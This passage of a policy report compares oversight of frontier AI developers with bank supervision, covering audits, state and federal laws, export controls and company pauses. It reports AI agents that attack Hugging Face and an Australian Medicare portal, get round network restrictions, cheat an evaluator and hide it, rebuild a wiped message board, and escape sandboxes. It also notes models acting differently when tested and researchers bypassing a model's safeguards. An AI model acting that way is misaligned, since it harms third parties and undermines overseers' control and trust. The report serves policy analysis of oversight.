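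Readers have to take much of the November assessment on trust. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted in a post reproduced by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them, saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the danger METR was worried about. In September, Cotra argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI, and that standards cannot develop if everyone has to rely on an evaluator's opaque judgement.

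McCandlish's reason for secrecy is serious, and the OCC gives similar reasons for keeping bank examinations confidential. But a bank examiner who reads a secret file can act on it, while METR can only report that it was worried. METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

### The investigation of OpenAI's July incident

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to investigate after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and METR published its account on 26 August. METR calls the work a partnership, its term for assessments in which the developer took part. Investigators of such an incident want to read the agents' transcripts, interview employees and study the training that may have encouraged the behaviour, and only the developer can give them that access.

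METR could not have started this investigation itself. Hugging Face knew that somebody had attacked it and disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI found four days later that its own agents were the likely attackers, according to the company's technical report. The victim of an attack may notice it but be unable to trace it to a model that another company is testing. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that METR is now also examining Anthropic's incidents, again with the company's agreement.

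California has since sued OpenAI, and its attorney general alleges that the attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". That allegation has not been tested in court. The suit may give the state a legal means of obtaining internal records against the company's wishes, which no evaluator has.

### The dismissal of three OpenAI employees

In October OpenAI dismissed three employees who had worked on safety. A spokesperson told CNBC that the three had violated policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe OpenAI dismissed them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. Korbak had been the company's technical contact for the two organisations that investigated the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI disputed their account and said it remained committed to embedding external assessors.

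The two accounts are partly compatible, because an employee could break a confidentiality rule by telling an evaluator something the evaluator needed to know. The main dispute is whether the company would have dismissed someone for a similar breach that didn't involve evaluators, and outsiders can't settle that without seeing the messages and the policy.

Evaluators and the public heard the employees' side because two of the three posted about it. If all three had stayed silent, an evaluator might have noticed only that a familiar contact had stopped replying. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones. If he is right, evaluators will learn less from staff, whatever their contracts allow.

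Banking law forbids an insured bank from firing an employee for giving a federal banking agency information about a possible violation of the law or gross mismanagement. The protection covers only reports to the government, so it would not help a bank employee who spoke to a private evaluator.

### The Australian Medicare portal

An OpenAI agent also gained access to a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the Australian government learned of it only after a delay. ITPro lists the hacking of an Australian government website among the admissions that followed the Hugging Face breach.

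The government might have found traces in the portal's records if it had been looking and the agent's activity stood out from ordinary traffic. Even then, it would have needed OpenAI to confirm where the activity came from. An embedded evaluator who could freely search OpenAI's logs might have found the agent's access to the portal sooner, but an evaluator confined to a single training run would have found it only if it happened during that run.

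Banks have less freedom than AI developers over when to report. An American rule that took effect in 2022 gave them 36 hours to tell their supervisor about a computer incident serious enough to disrupt their business. Copying that rule would not be enough for AI, because it concerns harm to the bank's own operations, and a developer's agent can break into somebody else's system without disrupting the developer's business.

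## What auditors check, and against what standard

Even an auditor with perfect access would need a standard to compare the evidence with. Bank examiners have accounting rules, capital ratios and the records of hundreds of failed banks. Correia and colleagues used those records to test early warnings of failure.

Nobody can do this for AI developers. Auditors mainly check a developer against a safety framework that the developer wrote for itself, and experts dispute the tests that the framework relies on. There are also almost no losses to learn from. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, signed in July 2026, concerns the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. No publicly known incident involving a frontier model has reached that scale.

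### Compliance, adequacy and safety

A frontier AI framework is a developer's plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. In it, the developer states which dangerous abilities it will test for, what result will count as a warning and what it will then do. An auditor can ask whether the developer followed the framework (compliance), whether following it would keep the risk acceptably low (adequacy), or whether a particular model is safe, and the answers can differ.

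Suppose a developer promises to add stronger safeguards to any model that solves more than 60 of 100 difficult biology problems. Its staff give a new model one attempt at each problem, and it solves 52. They record the result, a safety committee approves it, and the company releases the model with ordinary safeguards. An auditor checking compliance would read the records, interview the staff and find nothing wrong.

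An auditor who checked whether the promise was adequate might ask why the limit was 60, and learn that nobody had studied what a person could do with help from a model that scored 50 or 70. The auditor might then give the model ten attempts at each problem, as a determined criminal would, and see it solve 81, which would show that the promise was too weak even though the developer kept it.

Even this would not settle whether the model is safe. The model might be little help to someone making a weapon if the hardest part is laboratory work that the problems leave out. Or it might be dangerous in a way the framework doesn't cover, such as being able to break into computer systems. A developer can also breach its framework when the model is harmless, for instance by skipping a required review.

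Compliance is the easiest of the three to audit, since documents and interviews provide most of the evidence. But a compliance audit favours developers that promise little, because a vague framework is hard to breach. Developers can also rewrite their frameworks, which Illinois allows if they publish the change and a justification within 30 days. The developer in the example could raise its limit from 60 to 85 and pass next year's audit even if its staff started giving models ten attempts. A bank cannot rewrite its capital requirement this way, but its examiners can also focus too much on process, as Silicon Valley Bank's did.

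Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy a law. Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator, thinks strong legal requirements can prevent companies from testing models just for show. Both could be right, since companies may well do the minimum under a law that requires only compliance, and requiring adequacy would at least give auditors grounds to object.

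### Why test results are weak evidence

Auditors who judge adequacy or safety have to rely partly on tests of the model, and even popular tests can be badly flawed. SWE-bench Verified gives a model 500 real problems from open-source software projects and runs automated checks on its solutions. OpenAI introduced it in 2024, after programmers had screened the problems for unfair checks. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of the benchmark and said it no longer measured coding ability well.

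According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4 per cent of them, about 82 problems or one in six of the whole benchmark, had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. The faulty checks lowered models' scores and the leaked problems raised them, so nobody could correct a score without knowing the size of both errors.

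The 138 problems were not a random sample, and the rest of the set probably has fewer faults. But coding should be one of the easiest abilities to test, because running a program shows whether it works. There is no equally direct check of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Rejecting correct answers is also a more serious error in tests of that ability, because it makes a dangerous model look safe.

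Tests also go out of date quickly. OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified about 18 months after introducing it, and even a sound test can go out of date just as fast if models start to solve nearly all of it. By the time an annual audit reaches its conclusions, the developer may already have replaced the model. Finally, some models behave differently when they can tell they are being tested, so good behaviour in a test may not continue in use.

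Incident reports could gradually supply the history that auditors lack. Illinois will require developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours and will publish anonymised totals each year from 2029. But it counts a loss of control only if someone is injured or killed. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so it would not qualify, though it might count under a separate clause about models that deceive their developers. The proposed federal FRONTIER Act would count any loss of control. This broader definition would be more useful to auditors because it would include near-misses, which are much more common than disasters.

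### What American law requires

Illinois has the only American law that will require frontier developers to hire independent auditors. California passed two laws that regulate auditors but don't require anyone to hire one. The FRONTIER Act would require two separate kinds of review.

| Measure | Status | Developers covered | What it examines | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law | Annual revenue above $500 million | Compliance | 1 January 2028 |
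| California SB 813 | Law | None (voluntary) | Risks of an AI system | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Law | None (regulates auditors) | Auditors' registration and conduct | 1 January 2029 |
| FRONTIER Act, audit | Bill | Revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over three years | Compliance | A year after enactment |
| FRONTIER Act, assessment | Bill | Revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years | Adequacy | A year after the government licenses an assessor with room for a client |

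Illinois's law and the FRONTIER Act apply only to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A company that grows past a threshold after the start dates in the table gets 90 days before the requirements apply to it.

#### Illinois

The Illinois audit covers compliance with the part of the Act on frameworks and transparency reports. The Act lists ten topics for the framework, including cybersecurity and the developer's internal use of its models. But the developer only has to describe how it "approaches" each topic, and it chooses its own danger thresholds. An auditor could report a missing topic, but the Act does not require the auditor to judge whether a threshold is too high. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the managers responsible for the framework have enough authority.

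Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires such an audit. Illinois also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel for reports from safety staff and to give the person who reported monthly updates. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). A $1 million penalty is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company the audit covers.

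The developer must publish a summary of the audit and a copy of the report within 30 days, but may redact trade secrets and material that could harm security or public safety. The attorney general has a right only to the redacted copy, whereas a bank supervisor can read everything its examiners find.

#### California

California's SB 813, as reproduced by GovBuddy (2026), requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set criteria for designating independent verification organizations. Developers do not have to use one. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 9 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the office of its author, Sen. Jerry McNerney.

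Legislators removed two ideas from the bill before passing it. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that an early draft would have told courts to presume, unless someone proved otherwise, that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care. That would have given developers a strong reason to volunteer for certification, but also let a lenient certificate protect a careless company. Under the final law, an audit is relevant in court but doesn't decide the case. A later draft would have set two standards, which the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described as minimum compliance with the law and an "advanced" level for systems that substantially exceeded it. The advanced level would have been closer to a test of adequacy.

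Newsom signed AB 1405 on the same day. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state must set up a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From then on, auditors must register before selling or conducting the audits the law covers, and members of the public can report an auditor's misconduct. In testimony on an earlier draft, reported by Citizen Portal, the California Chamber of Commerce called the register "premature", arguing that no objective standards exist for judging auditors. The criteria due under SB 813 may partly answer this objection if the agency finishes them on time, but that law also directs the agency to consult working groups that include AI companies' engineers.

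#### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, would have a new Commerce Department official, the Under Secretary for AI Security, set minimum requirements for frameworks. Compliance audits would then be more informative, because a developer could no longer pass by following a framework with almost nothing in it.

The largest developers would also have to retain a licensed independent verification organization to judge whether their frameworks, governance and safeguards are adequate. The organization would have a right of access to unredacted records and staff, would cover the developer's internal use of models, and would report at least every six months. It would send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not ask for changes before officials saw it. It would have to report any important limit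 on its access.

The bill defines mitigation as adequate if it makes a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. To apply this definition, an assessor must estimate the probability of a kind of disaster that has never happened. The definition also doesn't specify whose benefits count. If they include the developer's profits, the law could let a lucrative model pass with a level of risk that would make a less lucrative one fail.

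Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill with four colleagues on 23 July 2026. The House referred it to two committees that day, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no further action as of 9 September. Ted Lieu, who co-chairs the House AI caucus, called for a committee vote that month. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January 2027.

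If the bill did pass, it would stop states from imposing their own catastrophic-risk auditing, verification and incident-reporting duties on developers. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says this clause targets laws such as Illinois's, so the audits due there in 2028 might never begin.

#### Emergency orders

Under the FRONTIER Act, an assessor that thought a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and last up to 90 days, and each renewal would require a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Each violation would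 carry a penalty of up to $10 million per day, and deliberate violations would be crimes.

An inadequate framework is not enough to trigger these emergency powers. In the invented example, a score of 81 would be good evidence that the developer had set its limit carelessly, but much weaker evidence of a "present or impending" catastrophe, which the Secretary would have to show. The bill would also make such orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk.

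#### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on "super intelligence". The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

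An auditor of internal controls checks something close to compliance. Well before 2028, the accord could bring outside auditors into the companies that signed it, some of which had opposed stricter rules. But if a signatory dismissed an auditor who criticised it, the government could only complain, whereas Illinois will be able to fine a company that has no independent audit.

### Rules on auditors' independence

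Illinois's law and the FRONTIER Act's compliance audit have nearly identical financial rules for auditors and developers. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor but may not make the fee depend on the result. SB 813 likewise lets a designated organisation accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses.

These rules forbid a bonus for a favourable report, but a developer can still hire a more agreeable auditor the next year, as plants could under Gujarat's old system. Under all four measures, a developer that needs or wants an auditor chooses its own. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) reports that a draft federal bill that Anthropic privately shared with lawmakers would also have let companies pay their evaluators, although Anthropic has endorsed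 pooled funding. After the draft leaked and drew criticism, the company promised to rewrite parts of it.

AB 1405 covers auditors' jobs with the companies they audit, as well as their fees. An earlier version would have barred auditors from working for a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final law bars them from seeking or accepting a job there only while they are taking part in the audit. Studies of bank examiners' careers suggest that this change may matter less than it seems. But those examiners could choose among thousands of banks, and only a few AI developers could hire an AI auditor.

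The FRONTIER Act's licensing rules contain a stronger safeguard. Applicants would have to show that they are independent of the AI industry and disclose where their money comes from. The Under Secretary would have to revoke an assessor's licence if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the assessor had identified the problem and the developer had not made the recommended correction. Like the vigilant incentive that Bova and colleagues proposed, this penalty works only if the government can discover what the assessor missed.

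The Under Secretary would also have to revoke a licence if new technology made the assessor's methods obsolete. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, supports the bill partly because it would let competing assessors improve their methods instead of writing one method into law. Competition may well produce better tests, but developers could also choose the least demanding assessor.

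### Too few auditors

Some industry groups doubt that enough qualified auditors exist. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, has argued that no credible system of independent AI auditing exists yet, according to Tech Jacks Solutions (2026). Trade groups have a reason to say this about a requirement they dislike, but the work does need an unusual range of skills. Evaluation guidelines by O'Shaughnessy and colleagues call for experts in subjects such as privacy, mental health and cybersecurity, and recommend examining the incentives inside AI companies as well as the technology.

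Auditing can also be expensive. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article republished by the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, reports that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models, which OpenAI gave it free. The model METR used came from the same family as one that took part in the attack. Auditors who accepted such a gift might find it hard to prove their independence, but many could not afford to pay for the access themselves.

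Only a few companies would need these audits, so the shortage is less serious than it sounds. But there are also few experienced evaluators, and one of them, METR, already works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. A strict rule on independence from the industry could exclude some of the most capable candidates, because they rely on developers for access or used to work for them, while a loose rule would admit evaluators with the ties that critics already complain about. Accounting firms could supply more staff, and AB 1405 exempts licensed accountants from some of its requirements, but few accountants know how to test a frontier model.

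### Do audits favour incumbents?

The conservative newsletter Amuse on X argues that a shortage of assessors could work like a ban. A company with $5 billion in revenue can keep an assessor on retainer and survive a delay, but "a lab of 12 engineers" may run out of money waiting. The newsletter also cites a report that OpenAI's lobbyists support parts of the FRONTIER Act.

The bill's thresholds answer much of this objection. The newsletter itself accepts that only very large developers would need a licensed assessor. A lab of 12 engineers would not even need the compliance audit unless it or its affiliates had spent $1 billion on AI within three years. It would still have to publish a report with each new frontier model and disclose serious incidents, but this would cost far less than an audit. The bill would put its heaviest duties on companies of OpenAI's size, although OpenAI could be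 supporting it in the hope of burdening rivals.

The objection is stronger for a company that has just grown past the highest threshold. It would have 90 days to retain an assessor, and established rivals might already have hired the best ones. The bill allows for scarcity only at the start, when the deadline would not begin until the government had licensed an assessor with room for a client. A single assessor with room for one client would start the deadline for every developer already above the threshold. Amuse on X proposes that assessors publish their waiting times, give written reasons for a refusal, and accept evidence from a developer's previous assessor. Accepting that evidence would also make it easier to leave a strict assessor for a lenient one. The bill would have the Government Accountability Office report on the market for assessors each year.

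The thresholds also create a safety problem because the Under Secretary could raise them but not lower them. If developers learned to train dangerous models with less money and computing power, more of those models would fall below the thresholds, and only Congress could extend the audits to cover them.

California may settle some of these questions before Congress does. Newsom asked a group of experts to report in November 2026 on whether developers of the most powerful systems should have to admit embedded evaluators and whether the state should set standards for what counts as an adequate audit.

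## Who can delay or stop the deployment of an AI system

An auditor may conclude that a model is dangerous, but someone else must decide whether to delay or withdraw it. In AI, that is usually the developer. A bank supervisor, by comparison, can act in stages, from sending a bank a private notice to terminating its deposit insurance, and the bank normally stays open until the final stage. The US Commerce Department used export law to keep two AI models off the market for most of June 2026, and the European Commission gained some power over such decisions that August.

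### Sanctions after release

Graded sanctions suit banking because most problems there develop slowly. A bank that lends carelessly can improve its practices over several months while it keeps serving customers. AI developers can also take intermediate steps, such as limiting a model to approved customers, blocking certain kinds of request or cutting off the model's internet access.

These steps work after release only if the developer still controls the model. When a model runs on the developer's computers, the developer can switch it off for everyone within hours. A developer that publishes the model's weights gives up this control, because anyone who has copied them can keep running the model or retrain it to remove its safeguards. An order to withdraw such a model would stop the developer from distributing it but would not remove existing copies.

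*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues that an irreversible decision is under control only if someone can prevent it beforehand. Because the release of an open model can't be reversed, a supervisor would have to act before release, without evidence of how people use the model. Bank examiners, by contrast, can usually watch a practice for a while and raise the pressure gradually.

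### Harm before release

Even a review before release can come too late. Hassabis's proposal would give a standards body up to 30 days to review a model, but by then the developer may have spent months training, testing and using it.

Rosenbacke and colleagues summarise an account of an incident at OpenAI by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly established. Between May and July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal training and cybersecurity tests got round network restrictions, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, and broke into parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. Engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its significance until an audit in July. OpenAI wiped a message board that the agents had been using, but the agents built another within days of the tests restarting.

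Anthropic then searched about 141,000 records of its evaluations and found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which its models had gained access to organisations' live systems. Its agents also submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests between May and August, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026).

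Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that release may be the last of hundreds of decisions. By then, staff have chosen the training environments, decided which tests to run and classed some incidents as minor. A supervisor who wanted to prevent harm before release would need to know that the model existed and have a say earlier, for example when the developer first connects it to the internet or lets it work unattended.

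Signatories to the White House accord promise internal controls to monitor models during training as well as deployment, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), but the companies would still decide for themselves whether to stop. If Congress passed H.R. 9925, the bill's emergency orders could apply to development and internal use.

### What a month's delay costs

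A bank that receives a supervisor's notice still collects interest from its borrowers. A developer that has to hold back a new model still earns money from its older ones, but it must also pay for computing power it bought because it expected to grow. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by The Information that Anthropic entered computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, many of which commit it for years. A new model may also lead its rivals only briefly. If it would lead for four months, a one-month delay removes a quarter of that time.

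These large costs make sympathy for the developer more dangerous. In the inspection game, the more expensive a correction was, the less weight the regulator had to put on profit before it gave up inspecting. An official who would readily order a bank to tidy its loan files might hesitate to order a delay that could disrupt one of the largest share listings in history.

An expensive delay can also help a determined government, since the developer will concede a lot to end it quickly. Delays and withdrawals can harm users too. When Anthropic withdrew its Fable 5 model in June, a Seattle entrepreneur who used it to build his company's software said that the loss would slow him down. An official who considers such users is not necessarily protecting the developer's profits, although the developer has every reason to mention those users.

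### The European Commission's powers

Since August 2025 the European Union's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, to document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. Developers of models that could cause large-scale harm must also test for weaknesses, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattack. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) notes that publishing such a model under an open licence does not exempt its developer.

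The Commission could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, adds that the Commission can evaluate a model before release. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million.

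A fine of three per cent of annual turnover is about 11 days' sales. A developer that expected to lose more than that by waiting could treat the fine as a cost of releasing on time, so the power to take a model off the market is a stronger threat. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

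The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August. One set covered security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models already on the market. The Commission did not name the recipients, but they included developers of some of the most advanced models. Another set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training material nor joined informal talks about compliance. The requests did not in themselves mean that anyone had broken the law, and in October the Commission was still reviewing replies.

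So far, the AI Office's supervision has been closer to passive. It reads what developers send it, and it wrote to them after well-publicised incidents or when a required document was visibly missing. Mätzler, whose firm represents model developers, describes the approach before August as "very cooperative". But etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is building secure test environments so that it does not have to rely on developers' own information, and Mätzler mentions a new whistleblower tool. If a developer's answers are insufficient, the AI Office may evaluate the model itself.

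The Commission doesn't have to restrict a model, however. The Swiss supervisor sent Credit Suisse demands for years without preventing its collapse. The Commission does not appear to have restricted any model yet, so it has not had to make a decision that would cost a developer a lot of money, and its sensitivity to developers' profits is untested.

The reach of the European Commission's power to recall a model is also uncertain. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, says the rules cover a model's whole life cycle. But a recall would only take a model off the European market, so an American developer could still use it internally. Developers could also keep a model out of Europe.

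### Export controls on Anthropic's models

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations that defend computer systems.

Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, soon got around some of Fable's safeguards. They got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned this to White House officials on 11 June during a call about something else. Hindustan Times' *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat* relays Politico's different account, in which Amazon was answering the administration's request for feedback.

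Officials spent much of the next day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. Amodei told them the weakness was narrow. The Commerce Department then gave the company 90 minutes, and afterwards banned all foreign nationals from using Fable or Mythos, including those living in the United States and those on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

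The two sides disagree about whether the danger justified the order. Anthropic said at the time that the government's letter gave no specific details of its concern. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, compared the order to the death penalty for a speeding offence. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight models the company tested could produce the same exploit. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but it named the models, so others could repeat the test.

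Officials had another complaint, which those tests do not address. The Spokesman-Review's *How Anthropic lost the White House’s trust* reports that the administration had approved a list of 111 organisations to receive Mythos, then learned that about 50 more already had it. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. Anthropic quickly revoked that company's access, and a person close to Anthropic denied that it had withheld the name. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act* quotes an unnamed official who called the export controls a last resort after "begging them for hours to work with us".

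Whoever was right, the department went from a request to a total shutdown within a day. The department resembled the early OCC, which could close a bank but had no milder sanction. Export law is designed to keep technology from foreigners, and it offers no obvious way to order a developer to fix a fault by a deadline while the product stays on sale.

#### How the restrictions ended

Private talks ended the suspension. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests, and reported that it stopped the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time. The classifier also blocks harmless programming requests more often than before. The government let selected American organisations use Mythos again from 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June.

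In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in a letter that the department could restore the restrictions if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed, according to DW. Anthropic also promised officials earlier access to its most capable models, staff to help test them and computing power.

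The department learned of the problem from a tip rather than through its own inspections, although government testers had examined Fable's safeguards before its launch. It still acted before anyone had shown that the flaw had caused harm, which a purely passive supervisor would not have done.

The order itself shows little concern for Anthropic's profits. Investors had recently valued the company at $965 billion, and it had filed to sell shares to the public. Nolan describes the controls as a threat to its existence. Some officials had warned against such a drastic step, but their reasons are not public. According to one official, after the controls took effect, Lutnick began presenting himself as a friend of Anthropic who was trying to save an innovative American company. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, argues that the planned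 share sale gave Anthropic strong reasons to end the dispute.

A government that ignores a firm's profits may still be acting for reasons other than safety. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare, and the administration had labelled the company a supply-chain risk. One official said that the June dispute united rival factions in the administration against a common enemy. Outsiders cannot tell how much this hostility influenced the government's actions, because it published no technical findings. A requirement to give written reasons would have exposed the government's case if it was weak and strengthened it if it was good.

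OpenAI's case was milder. The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that, after talks with the government, OpenAI at first released GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners. That limit also ended within weeks through informal negotiation. Ramzanali and Lenhart cite the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who call such methods "presidential regulation" and consider them less transparent, accountable and stable than statutes or ordinary rule-making.

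The administration has since written a framework for new models, which *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) described in mid-October as a de facto licensing system. The administration had not yet released it publicly, and outsiders did not know which models it covered. Jay Clayton, who leads the administration's task force on AI, said that month that the public wants the government to be "the cop on the beat". He also said he wanted candid talks with companies without "holding people back" from developing the technology. The wish not to hold developers back could reflect a public interest in innovation as much as concern for profits, and the task force has yet to show how it would choose between safety and speed.

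### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI has stopped some of its own work without an order to. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026) that the company paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August.

In September a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI then halted training of its most capable models for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause it had teams of agents try to escape their restricted environments. Some escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed those flaws and resumed training on 1 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes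 frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that the company has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Reuters relayed in September.

The pauses were reactive, since each followed an incident. But during the second pause OpenAI looked for weaknesses that had not yet caused an incident, as an active supervisor would. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of test results, before any customer had used it. All three decisions presumably cost the company money, which is some evidence that a developer will sometimes put safety ahead of profit. However, OpenAI already had another flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, to sell, and it has not published the reasoning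 that would show how much cost it was willing to accept.

OpenAI also decided for itself when it was safe to resume. A company that shelves a release may still use the model internally, which is where the damage in July began.

### Anthropic's conditional commitment

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

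The old promise depended only on the state of the safeguards, while the new one also depends on the company's position in the market. The company now explicitly considers what it could lose to competitors by pausing. This change matters most in a close race. If two developers are level and both follow this policy, neither has a significant lead, so neither has to pause, however worried they are.

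There is a serious argument for a developer to stop only if its competitors do too. A developer that stops alone may lose its place at the frontier while less careful companies carry on, leaving the world no safer. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that each company can slow its own work but not its rivals'. The argument is weaker for harm from the developer's own systems. If one of its agents is about to break into a hospital's network, stopping the agent helps whether or not competitors stop too.

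Anthropic has stopped some work since February. In August it halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The company will evidently interrupt particular activities after an incident, but nobody has yet seen whether it would halt a whole model while a rival was catching up.

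### Can developers police themselves?

Part of the case for self-policing is that developers can act faster than regulators and know their own systems better. OpenAI could stop a training run at once and search its own systems for flaws, while the European Commission was still reviewing letters. Developers have also given up revenue without a legal order. Anthropic kept an earlier version of Mythos from the general public because of its hacking abilities, and it did so before any government restricted Mythos. Companies have commercial reasons for restraint too, since a model that attacks other people's systems will frighten customers and invite lawsuits.

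This kind of restraint depends on the people in charge. Hatheway objects that a safety regime that changes with the chief executive is not a real safety regime. Anthropic's February policy supports her objection, because the company was able to withdraw a commitment as soon as it became inconvenient. The commitment had no legal force, and nobody outside the company could hold it to its word.

The record of pauses is also hard to interpret, because the public hears when a developer pauses but rarely when staff ask for a delay and managers refuse. The known pauses may be only those that did little harm to the companies' business. All of them were short or partial, and the decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra became known through a press report.

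Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a test of whether anyone really has the power to stop a system. A developer would have to name the person who can stop it and show that this person had used or tested that power under independent observation. OpenAI has used the power, but when it announced that training had resumed, METR and Redwood had still not verified the fixes to its monitoring.

In June Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. Ramzanali and Lenhart report that Anthropic's leaked draft bill set such a high threshold for blocking a dangerous model that critics doubted the government would ever use the power. The threshold Anthropic finally supports will indicate how much outside control it is willing to accept.

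## Proposals to supervise AI developers, and safeguards against capture

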